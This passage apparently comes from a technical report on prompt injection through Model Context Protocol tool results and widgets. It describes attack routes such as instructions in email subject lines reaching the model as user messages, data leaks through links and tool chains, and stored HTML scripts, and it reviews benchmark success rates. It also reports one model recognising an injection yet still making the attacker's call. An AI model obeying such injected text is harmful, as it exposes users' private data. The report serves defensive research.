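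In an undated forum post, *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed to the model*, a developer reported testing ChatGPT with values that the model could not have guessed. Whenever a tool response included both structured content and text content, the model used the structured content and seemed to ignore the text. These are one person's tests, and they conflict with OpenAI's reference, which says that the model receives both.

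Suppose the mail server's developer has read only the overview and wants to keep strangers' text away from the model. The developer puts only a count in the text content and puts the message bodies in the structured content. A host that follows the overview gives the model only the count. ChatGPT also gives it the message bodies, although the panel looks the same in both. If the developer followed the core protocol's advice to repeat structured content as plain text, the model would receive the bodies in any host. A developer therefore has to assume that the model reads both fields.

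OpenAI delivers hidden metadata in a tool result only to the widget, and Salomon and colleagues likewise describe it as not intended for the model. The widget's template has a metadata field with the same name, but in ChatGPT that field can include a description of the widget that the model receives when the widget loads. The widget can also later send the model anything it received in the tool result's hidden metadata.

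#### Messages in the user's name

When a widget uses `ui/message`, it sends text with the role "user". The host *should* add this text to the conversation with that role, and *may* ask the user for consent first. A model that obeyed role markers perfectly would then treat the widget's text as a request from the user.

A widget can accidentally put a stranger's words in a user message, even if its developer means no harm. For example, each row of an inbox widget might have a button for drafting a reply, which sends the model a message quoting the email's subject line. The user clicked the button but didn't write the message and may not have seen it. If the stranger put an instruction in the subject line, the model now receives it in a user message, which carries more authority than a tool result. The developer can avoid this by having the button refer to the email by number, so that the model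 has to fetch the text with a tool and receives it labeled as a tool result.

Whether users see these messages seems to have varied. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Widget-originated ui/message now renders full message text in transcript (previously hidden)*, the developer of a carousel widget described putting all the data the model needed into `ui/message` because ChatGPT accepted the widget's context updates but then dropped them. ChatGPT originally hid these messages. After a change to its website, the site showed their full text as though the user had typed it, while the Android and iPhone apps still hid it.

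Another developer reported the same change in *Ui/message host implementation changed from window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage*. In *Bug*, a third wrote that a widget's message appeared in the conversation but did not make ChatGPT call the expected tool, while typing the same words did. All three posts are undated accounts by developers of their own apps, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now. But they suggest that a widget's message could differ from a typed one in visibility and effect, and that this difference changed while the widget stayed the same.

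The developers understandably saw the new display as a fault, since a long block of data in the middle of a chat is ugly. But it improves security, because a user who can see the text may notice words they would not have written. As a compromise, one reply on the forum suggested showing a short, readable message and letting the model fetch the bulky data by its identifier.

#### Context updates

A context update is less conspicuous by design. According to the launch post, widgets can "quietly update the model's context for later". Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest* specifies that an update does not trigger a reply. The host typically holds it until the user's next message, and each update overwrites the widget's previous one.

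So if the user selects the stranger's enquiry in the inbox and then asks an unrelated question about the calendar, the host may send the model details of the enquiry along with the question. The host *may* show the user what the widget sent. Unlike `ui/message`, the request has no field for a role, so each host decides how to label the text for the model. In one of A2UI's sample applications, for instance, the host writes the update into a store of interface data and sends that data with the user's next turn.

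ChatGPT can also do this through a saved "widget state". For widgets that work with images, the developer can divide that state into content for the model and private content for the panel. The two parts are clearly separated, but the developer has to put each piece of text in the correct one.

#### Tool calls by the widget

A widget can call its own server's tools without involving the model. By default, each tool is available to both the widget and the model. The developer can restrict a tool to the widget, which suits things like a refresh button, or to the model, in which case the host *must* reject the widget's calls to it.

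By default, a mail server's inbox panel can call the tool that sends email. Unless the server's developer has restricted that tool, only a consent prompt from the host could stop the call. The specification allows hosts to ask for consent but does not require it.

A widget can call only its own server's tools, so an inbox widget cannot call the calendar server. But it can send a message to the model, which has tools from both servers. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes this as an advantage of MCP Apps. A widget can request an outcome, such as scheduling a meeting, and the host routes the request through whatever the user has connected, subject to the user's consent. Text from a widget can therefore reach a server that the widget's code cannot call.

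### What the sandbox isolates

The host displays each widget in a sandboxed iframe, a web page embedded in another page with restricted access to the page around it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the sandbox prevents a widget from reading or changing the host's page, reading its cookies or stored data, running scripts in it or navigating it elsewhere. Unless the sandbox has a flaw, a malicious widget cannot copy the conversation or steal the cookies that keep the user logged in. All its communication has to go through messages that the host can refuse.

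Sandboxing depends partly on the frame's *origin*, the combination of protocol, domain and port that browsers use to separate websites. The A2UI guide explains that a frame allowed both to run scripts and to keep its own origin can escape, because it can reach the surrounding page and remove its own restrictions. This works only if the frame and the page share an origin, so Salomon and colleagues require any host that is a web page to place an intermediate frame, on a different origin, between itself and the widget.

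A2UI departs from the MCP Apps rule by letting its intermediate frame share the host's origin. It isolates the widget by withholding the same-origin permission from the inner frame, so the widget cannot use cookies or browser storage. ChatGPT loads widgets from a separate domain by default. OpenAI requires each plugin with a widget to have its own origin before it can be published, which also keeps plugins' stored data separate.

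The host also controls a widget's access to the user's device. A server can request access to the camera, microphone, location or clipboard, and the host may refuse. ChatGPT doesn't let widgets use the clipboard or the browser's pop-up dialogs, according to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*.

### The default network rules

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of browser rules that state which outside addresses a page may load from or contact. If a server declares no domains, Salomon and colleagues require the host to apply a strict policy:

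- scripts and styles may run if they are written into the page or come from the page's own origin;
- images and media may come from the page's own origin or be embedded in the page as data;
- the page may not open network connections;
- everything else, including pages nested inside the widget, is off.

A server that needs more can declare separate lists of domains, such as one for network connections, one for scripts and images, and one for nested pages. The host may be stricter than the declaration but must not permit any undeclared domain. (The specification's sample code is slightly looser than its written default, since it always permits connections to the widget's own origin.)

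The policy is a strong protection against a third party. If a stranger got a script into an honest inbox panel, the script could not upload the messages directly to the stranger's website, because the mail server's developer would not have declared that site. The policy protects much less against a malicious server, because the attacker writes the declaration and can list their own domain. The specification says hosts *should* warn users when a widget needs outside domains, but a harmless weather map and a widget that steals data may both need one.

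Nested pages weaken the policy further. OpenAI warns developers that a page embedded inside a widget follows its own CSP, so the widget's lists do not limit what that page contacts. ChatGPT blocks nested pages unless the developer declares them, and OpenAI asks for a justification when the developer submits the plugin.

A widget can also send data out through a link, since an address can contain data. The widget asks the host to open the address in the user's browser, and the widget's CSP does not govern what the browser then loads. Willison counts links among the outward channels in the lethal trifecta. The host can refuse the request or ask the user first, and ChatGPT has a list of approved destinations for links that redirect the user. The A2UI guide lists withholding permission for pop-up windows as a defence against leaks through links, but its recommended settings include that permission.

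Consent is the least certain of these protections because hosts can choose whether to ask for it. They can require approval for a widget's tool calls, may ask about its messages and may display its context updates. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask permission every time, before any change or only before important changes. A permission request can stop an injected action only if the user understands what they would be approving.

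A host may stream a tool call's inputs to the widget while the model is still writing them. These inputs can contain private details from the conversation, so streaming them could disclose those details before the user has approved the call. If a tool needs approval, ChatGPT withholds its inputs until the user approves the call.

### Words that pass through permitted channels

If the stranger's extra sentence is in the subject line, the inbox displays it as a row of text, which is harmless. When the user clicks the row, the widget sends a context update with the sender and subject to tell the model which message is open. The host checks that the request is well formed, logs it and stores the text, then gives the text to the model when the user next types something.

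The sentence has reached the model even though every protection worked as intended, because the channel exists to deliver text there. No script has left the frame, and the widget has contacted no outside address. The widget uses the template that the host approved, and the log is complete, though a log only helps somebody investigate later.

*App Security Whitepaper* describes widgets as passing "narrowly scoped UI state" back to ChatGPT. That limits how much private information leaves the widget, but even a single selected row can contain text written by a stranger. Salomon and colleagues give examples of threats, including harmful HTML, sandbox escape, unauthorised tool calls, theft of the host's data and phishing. They do not list text that steers the model through a permitted message, although a misled model might cause some of the same harms.

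Hosts could close the channels, but widgets would lose much of their usefulness. One example in the launch post is a contract viewer in which the user approves or flags clauses and the model sees each decision. The model needs to know which clause the user flagged, but not necessarily the clause's wording in the same message, so the widget could send just the clause number and the word "approved" or "flagged". Like a strict output schema, this keeps free text out of the message, but it fails once the user asks what the clause means, because the model then needs the wording.

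A widget can mislead people as well as models. It can show a false payment request or a convincing fake login form without breaking any technical rule. Salomon and colleagues advise hosts to mark a widget's boundary clearly, but their specification also lets a server request a widget with no visible border. The host makes the final decision. OpenAI requires widgets to identify their developer and warns administrators in its whitepaper about misleading widgets in custom apps.

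### Malicious HTML stored in the data

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri raise a concern about stored cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which someone saves a script as ordinary data and it later runs in another person's browser. They work for Akamai, which sells security services for web applications and AI systems, and wrote shortly before the July 2026 version of MCP came out.

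In MCP Apps, the attack begins when someone uses an MCP tool to store a record containing HTML or a script. A widget later displays the record to another user, and the script runs inside the panel. Zavodchik and colleagues accept that the sandbox would prevent a complete takeover of the agent, but warn that the attacker could still change what the panel displays, ask the user for sensitive information, and read any data in the panel and send it to the attacker's servers.

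The default CSP uses the `unsafe-inline` setting to permit scripts written into the page, because templates usually bundle their own code that way. Under this setting, the browser cannot distinguish the developer's script from one that arrived with the data. A template that inserts a subject line into the page as HTML could therefore run any script it contained.

Sending the data out is harder than the warning suggests. An attacker who can only write to the database cannot change the server's declared domains, and the default policy has none. The script would need a declared domain that the attacker can use, or one of the permitted channels, such as a link or a call to a tool that sends email. Zavodchik and colleagues do not discuss the CSP and report no test or incident, so their article is evidence of a possible weakness but not of how many widgets have it.

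The recommended fix is output encoding, which converts the characters that mark HTML code so that the browser displays them as text. This is more reliable than any comparable fix for language models, because a browser has separate operations for inserting text and inserting HTML. OpenAI tells developers to treat structured content as untrusted input, and the sample widget in its guide inserts the dice result as text. Popular frameworks such as React also encode text by default. The risk is greatest when developers bypass this encoding, perhaps to show an email with its original formatting.

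A script that gets through can do more than Zavodchik and colleagues describe, because it runs with the widget's own abilities, including `ui/message`. An attacker who could previously only leave text in a mailbox could then write to the model in the user's name, at a time of their choosing and without the user clicking anything, unless the host asks for consent. Encoding prevents this by keeping the script from running, but it does not affect a plain sentence in the same email, which contains nothing to encode and remains readable to the model.

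## Controlled experiments with injected tool results

Researchers use simulated mailboxes and banks to measure how often a model follows an injected instruction. They put the instruction in data that a tool will return, then give an AI agent an ordinary request that leads it to read that data.

### The parts of a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) appeared five months before MCP and set the pattern for most later experiments. Its agents call tools directly, without a protocol, but they run the same loop of call, result and next call as an MCP host. Each test has four parts.

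1. The user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the appointments on a certain day.
2. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The instruction sits where an outsider could have written it, in data that the agent has to read for the user task.
3. A security check inspects the simulated accounts after the run, for example to see whether the email went out.
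4. A utility check inspects the accounts and the agent's answer to see whether the user's task succeeded.

Both checks are short programs. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo covers office work (email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Its 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, paired within each area, gave 629 test cases. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949, with all the added cases in office work. Some of the new injection tasks concern mass theft of data and came from *agentdojo inspect*, an adaptation listed in the US government's data catalogue. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the injected instructions sit inside realistic content, not at the end of a tool's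 reply. AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal on its own as a user request to check whether the agent could achieve it.

Injected text can disrupt the user's task even when the attack fails, so the attack success rate can be misleading without the utility check. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash never achieved the attacker's goal in 20 banking tests, but it completed the user's task in only 60% of them, compared with 100% when there was no attack.

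An agent can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's. *Kairos* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was tested on the Slack tasks, the attacker succeeded in 88.6% of cases and the user in 60.0%. These rates add up to 148.6%, so both succeeded in at least 48.6% of cases. In those cases, the user would have had a correct result and little reason to suspect anything.

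A check on the final state can miss cases where the model followed the injected instructions. One test in *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model that made the attacker's tool calls every time. Some of these cases still did not count as successes, for instance because the agent had not yet received the data the attacker wanted.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, 33.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.3% against Claude 3 Opus, according to figures reprinted in *CorrGRPO* (2026). It succeeded in only 1% of cases against Command R+, but that model completed just 25% of user tasks without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since a weak model often fails at the attacker's task as well.

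That pattern has not lasted. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo on seven models up to late September 2026, with no defences added around the model. In the table, a three-attempt score is the share of test positions where at least one of three different instructions succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo's own goals, one attempt | AgentDojo's own goals, three attempts | Wrong version of the user's task, three attempts | Harmful version of the user's task, three attempts |
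| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

The fall from 47.7% to around 1% is partly real and partly due to a change in the test. The 2024 attack surrounded the attacker's goal with a message that gave it priority, whereas Gong and colleagues planted only the instruction. But the 2024 attack also fails against newer models, with no success in 20 banking tests on each of the two 2026 models in *aiAuthZ*. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time.

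The samples are also small. Scores for AgentDojo's own goals differ in steps of about 0.7 points, which implies roughly 135 test positions per model. A score of 0.7% is therefore one successful attack, and a model with no successful attacks in 135 tests could still have a true rate of about 2%. The single-attempt scores do not show which of these models is safest.

Success rates are quite different in other test environments, so a single rate for "current models" is meaningless without the name of the test. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks meant to send a confidential email to the wrong recipient succeeded up to 88% of the time, depending on the model. *Bounded Agents* cites success rates of 0.5 to 8.5% for 13 leading models over 272,000 attacks in an arena run by the company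 Gray Swan, and 13 to 43% for six models on another benchmark.

### Small changes to what the user asked for

AgentDojo's attackers usually want something unrelated to the user's request. Gong and colleagues also tested attackers who want the user's task done slightly wrong. For example, if the user requests a recurring payment of 50, the attacker plants an instruction to pay 51 or to start the same payment a day later. These attacks succeeded more often than those with AgentDojo's own goals against every model in the table. With three attempts, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.3% for AgentDojo's own goals and 32.4% for wrong versions of the task.

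Delaying a payment by a day is worth less to an attacker than stealing a security code, and the two kinds of attack also had different success checks. For the altered tasks, the agent only had to make the specified tool call, while AgentDojo's own goals require a changed final state. Gong and colleagues therefore do not claim that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better with altered tasks. But their results suggest that models resist the standard tests partly because the injected instructions are obviously out of place. A request that fits the task is harder to recognize as an attack, a difficulty Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found with their pairs of work emails.

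The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* sorts banking requests by how much they leave for the agent to decide. Its attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open and 13.9% of the time when the user had specified it.

### The same text in a result and in a description

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models are more likely to follow hostile text in a tool's description or in its output. It gave 13 models AgentDojo's tasks and an extra tool controlled by the attacker. It put identical text in either the tool's description or its output, and kept everything else the same.

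Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the attacker's text was in the tool's output and 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so knowing a model's rank on one route helped very little in predicting its rank on the other.

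For most models, testing only tool outputs understated the worse rate only slightly. The median gap was 1.4 percentage points, and the mean of 9.1 points came largely from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Which route was weaker was also fairly consistent for a given model. The weaker route on three of AgentDojo's four areas was also the weaker one on the fourth 76.9% of the time.

This is good evidence that results for tool poisoning do not carry over to tool results. It is less direct evidence about email, because the injected text was at the end of an attacker's own tool output. In the stranger's enquiry, it would be surrounded by ordinary correspondence in an honest server's reply.

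### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

The November 2026 study by Shaikh and Montaruli covers many more routes, all of them through a malicious MCP server. Over three days in July 2026, they ran their 45 scenarios on 18 models in each of 12 frameworks, for 9,720 combinations. Each agent had access to the malicious server and a benign one with tools for handling files and making web requests. A shared folder contained a fake secret. A "canary" web server stood in for the attacker's website and logged every request.

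A combination counted as vulnerable if the canary logged a request or if the agent sent a tool call that served the attack. Excluding errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 combinations (22.9%) were vulnerable. The canary received the secret itself in 255 of them, or 2.8% of the 9,215. That 2.8% probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 vulnerable runs the agent sent its call to a tool on the malicious server, which gave a dummy answer in the experiment. A real attacker's server would have kept whatever the call contained.

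The pooled rate mixes several routes, which the results by attack class partly separate.

| Route | Attack class | Vulnerable runs | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool descriptions | Tool poisoning | 1,460 of 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Tool inputs | Parameter binding | 108 of 208 | 51.9% |
| Tool responses | Confused deputy | 161 of 627 | 25.7% |

The figure for parameter binding covers 208 runs, which amount to one scenario, since each scenario ran on 216 combinations of model and framework. The rate may be alarmingly high simply because that scenario was effective. By the same count, the figure for responses comes from three scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli also list plain injection through tool results as its own class, but their main results give no separate rate for it. The 25.7% is therefore the nearest available number, and there too the hostile text came from the malicious server,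 not from a stranger's email relayed by an honest server.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Success rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two of the others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI refuses duplicate tool names, which stopped some attacks before they reached the model, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call.

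In 4 of the 10 runs where Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, it identified the text as a prompt injection but then still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

Repeating the whole experiment changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so chance is not a serious concern for that figure. The model ranking is a less reliable guide to attacks through tool results, because most of the scenarios used the description field. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure whether the agents could complete the user's task without an attack, so their results cannot be used to distinguish a model that resists attacks from one that is bad at using tools. AgentDojo's utility check was meant to solve this problem.

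Finished applications seem to vary more in their susceptibility to prompt injection than frameworks do. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven MCP clients and found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop but high susceptibility in the code editor Cursor. They tested poisoned tool descriptions, so their comparison does not show how the clients would handle an email containing injected instructions.

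### Whether MCP makes attacks more likely to succeed

The studies so far compare models, routes or applications. In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot instead compared agents with and without MCP and concluded that the protocol's architecture amplifies attack success by 23 to 41%.

The experiment used 312 attack scenarios adapted from an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, 398 adapted from AgentDojo, and 137 written for it. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used their tools through MCP servers in one condition and called equivalent functions directly in the other. The planted texts, the prompting and the network delay were the same in both.

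| Type of attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in a resource, such as a file | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Server's request for text from the host's model ("sampling") | not applicable | 67.2% | none |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

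The "23 to 41%" range is in percentage points and omits the smallest gain, 16.6 points. The overall success rate doubled. Maloyan and Namiot give no margins of error, but with 847 scenarios, chance would move an overall rate by only three or four points, too little to explain the 26-point gap.

The overall row is harder to interpret. The figure without MCP is the plain average of the three rows above it, but the figure with MCP is not the plain average of its rows, with or without sampling, and the paper does not explain the weighting. Including sampling would make the comparison unfair because it has no counterpart without MCP. The average gain across the three rows that do have a counterpart is still about 27 points.

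A larger doubt is what caused the gap between the two conditions. In both, the model receives tool results as text in a single context window. Maloyan and Namiot blame MCP's lack of isolation between servers and of labels showing where text came from, but ordinary function calls lack them too. They did show that adding isolation to MCP lowers the attack success rate, but they did not change one feature at a time to find out what caused the original gap. It could come from something incidental, such as how their MCP version formatted the results or where it placed the planted text.

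Their comparison with published scores gives much weaker support. They report that the AgentDojo scenarios succeeded 38.7% of the time over MCP, compared with "less than 25%" originally. But the 2024 results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B (the predecessor of their Llama model) average 33.9%, which would make the gain about 5 points.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models. Attacks succeeded less often overall with MCP (62.6%) than with function calling (73.5%), but these totals include conventional software attacks, such as malformed data. Attacks aimed at the model itself succeeded more often with MCP (68.3%) than with function calling (59%). The function-calling rate for these attacks also varied by cloud provider, from 55.4% on Microsoft's cloud to 63% on Amazon's,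 a difference nearly as large as the one between MCP and function calling.

In both experiments, model-directed attacks succeeded somewhat more often over MCP, but the size of the increase differed widely, and neither experiment isolated a cause. Maloyan and Namiot used only models from 2024. The claim that MCP's architecture by itself doubles the risk is therefore unproven.

MCP could more plausibly increase risk by making it easy to connect many servers. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests with one compromised server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. They don't report the same comparison for an agent without MCP, which might show the same rise if it had as many tools.

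### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
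| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore it again, especially if the host, the tools and the user's request are the same. In Shaikh and Montaruli's repeat run, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result as before. If every combination had the same 22.9% chance of being vulnerable in each run, only about two thirds would have matched.

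Trying several different instructions helps the attacker, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. On Gong and colleagues' document tasks, where the attacker wanted a wrong answer, a single instruction worked against GPT-5.6 Sol 15.9% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 40.5% of cases. The measured rate for three different instructions was 33.0%, because some tasks were easy to attack and on others every instruction failed.

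In an extreme case, an attack always works on 1% of users' setups and never works on the rest, so its average success rate is 1%. Sending a hundred emails to one user gives the attacker a 1% chance of succeeding, while sending one email to each of a hundred randomly chosen users gives a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who doesn't care whose data they steal therefore has much better odds than one who targets a particular person.

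Dependence can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may succeed more often in later attempts. Because many people use the same model in the same host, a message that works on one of them may work on thousands. But a user or a mail provider may notice the early attempts and block the sender. The 63% illustrates how small risks accumulate, but it doesn't predict what will happen to any particular mailbox.

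### Real use, new attacks and widgets

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the hostile text themselves, so their rates describe only what happens when such text is present. How often real users are affected also depends on how many attackers send such messages, how many of the messages an assistant opens, and which tools the user has connected. An attack that works 0.1% of the time may succeed more often in practice than one that works 10% of the time, if attackers send the first to millions of people and rarely use the second.

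Fixed tests are also a poor guide to unpublished attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from known techniques and acknowledge that a model may have been trained on similar ones, a concern Ye and colleagues also raised. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack failed every time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with an injection detector, but attacks that adapted to the same combination succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

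None of these experiments includes a widget. A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no experiment measuring injection through MCP Apps widgets or similar panels in a chat. Claims about the risks of widget messages and context updates are therefore inferred from the specifications and from how models generally treat text.

Rates for tool results cannot replace measurements on widgets, because a widget's message can reach the model in the user's name. Sakib and colleagues showed that just moving a text from a tool's output to its description can change a model's success rate by more than 60 points. Whether the user role would have as large an effect is unknown. A realistic test would also need a simulated user who clicks on things and a host that decides what to display and when to ask for consent, and AgentDojo has neither.

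## Surveys of MCP servers and the applications that use them

Several teams have examined published MCP servers and applications to see how common the conditions for prompt injection are. They looked for tools that return text written by strangers, combinations of tools that would allow data theft, and hosts that run tools without asking the user.

### Servers on the public internet

Nobody has a complete count of MCP servers, because many run only on their users' own computers. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official registry. Two other counts use data from the scanning company Censys to cover servers open to the internet. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) gives 12,520 for late April 2026, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gives about 21,000 for 1 May. The difference is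 too large to be a week's growth, so the two searches probably defined a server differently.

Padilla, an independent security researcher, gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including registries, code-hosting sites and internet scanners, and sent each one an MCP handshake. Over four runs in July 2026, 640 servers replied correctly. Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them, checked the most serious findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers.

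Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard system for logging in and granting access, but some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. Only one run counted the servers whose tools needed no credentials at all, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%). The sample also leaned towards open servers because Padilla left out those that refused the test requests.

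*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used a similar method, taking candidates from two security search engines and confirming them with a handshake. According to Padilla, it covered 7,973 servers and also found that most lacked OAuth, but it did not test the servers' tools. Such counts go out of date quickly, as 41.6% of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later.

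These figures measure exposure, which is a different problem from injection. An outsider can call an open server's tools directly, without a language model. The mail server in the earlier example could require a login, pass all of Padilla's tests and still deliver the stranger's enquiry to the model. An open server that only converts currencies might never return text written by a stranger.

Padilla explicitly excluded attacks in which outside content misleads the host's model. The results list 22 servers under "prompt injection", but for that category the scanner sent its own test text to the tools and checked for signs such as the tools returning it. It did not test whether a third party's text could reach a user's model.

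### Predicting weaknesses from tool descriptions

Zhang and colleagues studied that route directly by asking whether tools' names, descriptions and input schemas are enough for an analyst to identify the tools that pass on strangers' text. For 3,007 of the servers in the registry (16.0%), an analyst would have nothing else to examine, because they offered a remote address but no public code or package.

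Their program uses GPT-5.4 in two stages. In the first, the model guesses which data sources and processing steps lie behind each tool, and ordinary code assembles the guesses into possible paths from an outside source to the tool's output. The model is told to include unlikely paths, so that the program misses as few as possible. In the second stage, the model rates each path on four points:

- whether the outside text would survive unchanged;
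- whether an outsider could write to the source;
- whether the output can contain free text;
- whether the server filters out instructions.

If a path looks dangerous, the program flags the tool and describes how an attack might work.

The team drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and took up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. The servers were open source, so people could check the program's predictions against code it had not been given. The program flagged 143 tools, and its predictions were confirmed less often as the evidence became more direct.

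| Evidence available to the human reviewers | Result for the 143 flagged tools |
| --- | --- |
| Tool descriptions only | The predicted attack was plausible for 85.3% |
| Source code as well | The predicted attack was at least partly plausible for 75.5% |
| A run of the tool with harmless inputs | Outside content reached the output in a form that could carry instructions for 72.7% |

When the source code contradicted a prediction, it was usually because the tool returned only an identifier or a count, or reworked the text. Few tools deliberately filtered outside text. Of the 143 tools, 132 did not sanitise it at all, five sanitised it partially and six did so effectively. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but this rule has evidently had little effect on these tools.

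Zhang and colleagues then tried to confirm the weakness in every tool they could test safely. They put a harmless marker in an outside source they controlled, such as an issue or a message, and checked whether the tool returned it. They then replaced the marker with injection text inside their own running copy of the server, so that no hostile text appeared on a public service. They confirmed the weakness in 95 tools, 94 of which the program had flagged. A simpler agent using the same model caught 81. Most of its misses were in collaboration services, where it treated operations such as merging a code change as trusted, even though the response contains a title written by another user.

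The program caught 94 of the 95 tools confirmed to be vulnerable, partly because it flagged 143 tools, or 81% of the total. Picking 143 tools at random would have caught about 77 of the 95. The program still did much better than chance, since only one of the 34 tools it did not flag was confirmed to be vulnerable. Nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate, because the 82 unconfirmed tools include some that the team could not test without paying for an account or putting other people at risk.

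Zhang and colleagues count a tool as vulnerable if text that an outsider controls can reach the model in a form that can still carry instructions, whether or not any model obeys them. They chose this definition because an attack's success depends so much on the model and the wording. By this definition, a mail server that returns the body of each message unchanged is vulnerable, even though it is working as intended.

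The 95 confirmed tools, 54% of the sample, have a route for injection but not necessarily a bug. All 20 servers handle outside data, so the share among MCP tools in general is probably lower. The researchers carried out one complete attack, on an unmodified server for controlling a web browser. An agent asked to summarise a page followed instructions in it and sent them fake login data. They reported the problem to the server's maintainer. They also advise developers to limit what tools return. For example, a tool that only needs to report a status should not also return free text.

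### Chains of legitimate tools

Getting text into the model meets only one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for all three. In what they call a parasitic toolchain attack, an attacker's text enters through one tool and causes the model to fetch private data with a second and send it out with a third. None of the servers is malicious, and the attacker does not need to know in advance which ones the user has connected.

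Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub, keeping only servers that they could start with a single command. A language model read the tool descriptions and picked out 5,666 tools that seemed to have at least one of the three capabilities. The team then ran these tools in the code editor Cursor to see whether they did what their descriptions suggested, and three people checked the results. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of all those collected) on 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one of the capabilities.

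| Capability | Tools | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reaches private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Only two servers could complete the chain alone, but users connect several. A random set of five servers from this collection would have about a 4% chance of including all three capabilities, and a set of ten would have about a 21% chance. These percentages only illustrate how quickly the chance rises as servers are added, because users do not choose at random and many hosts have web search or file access built in.

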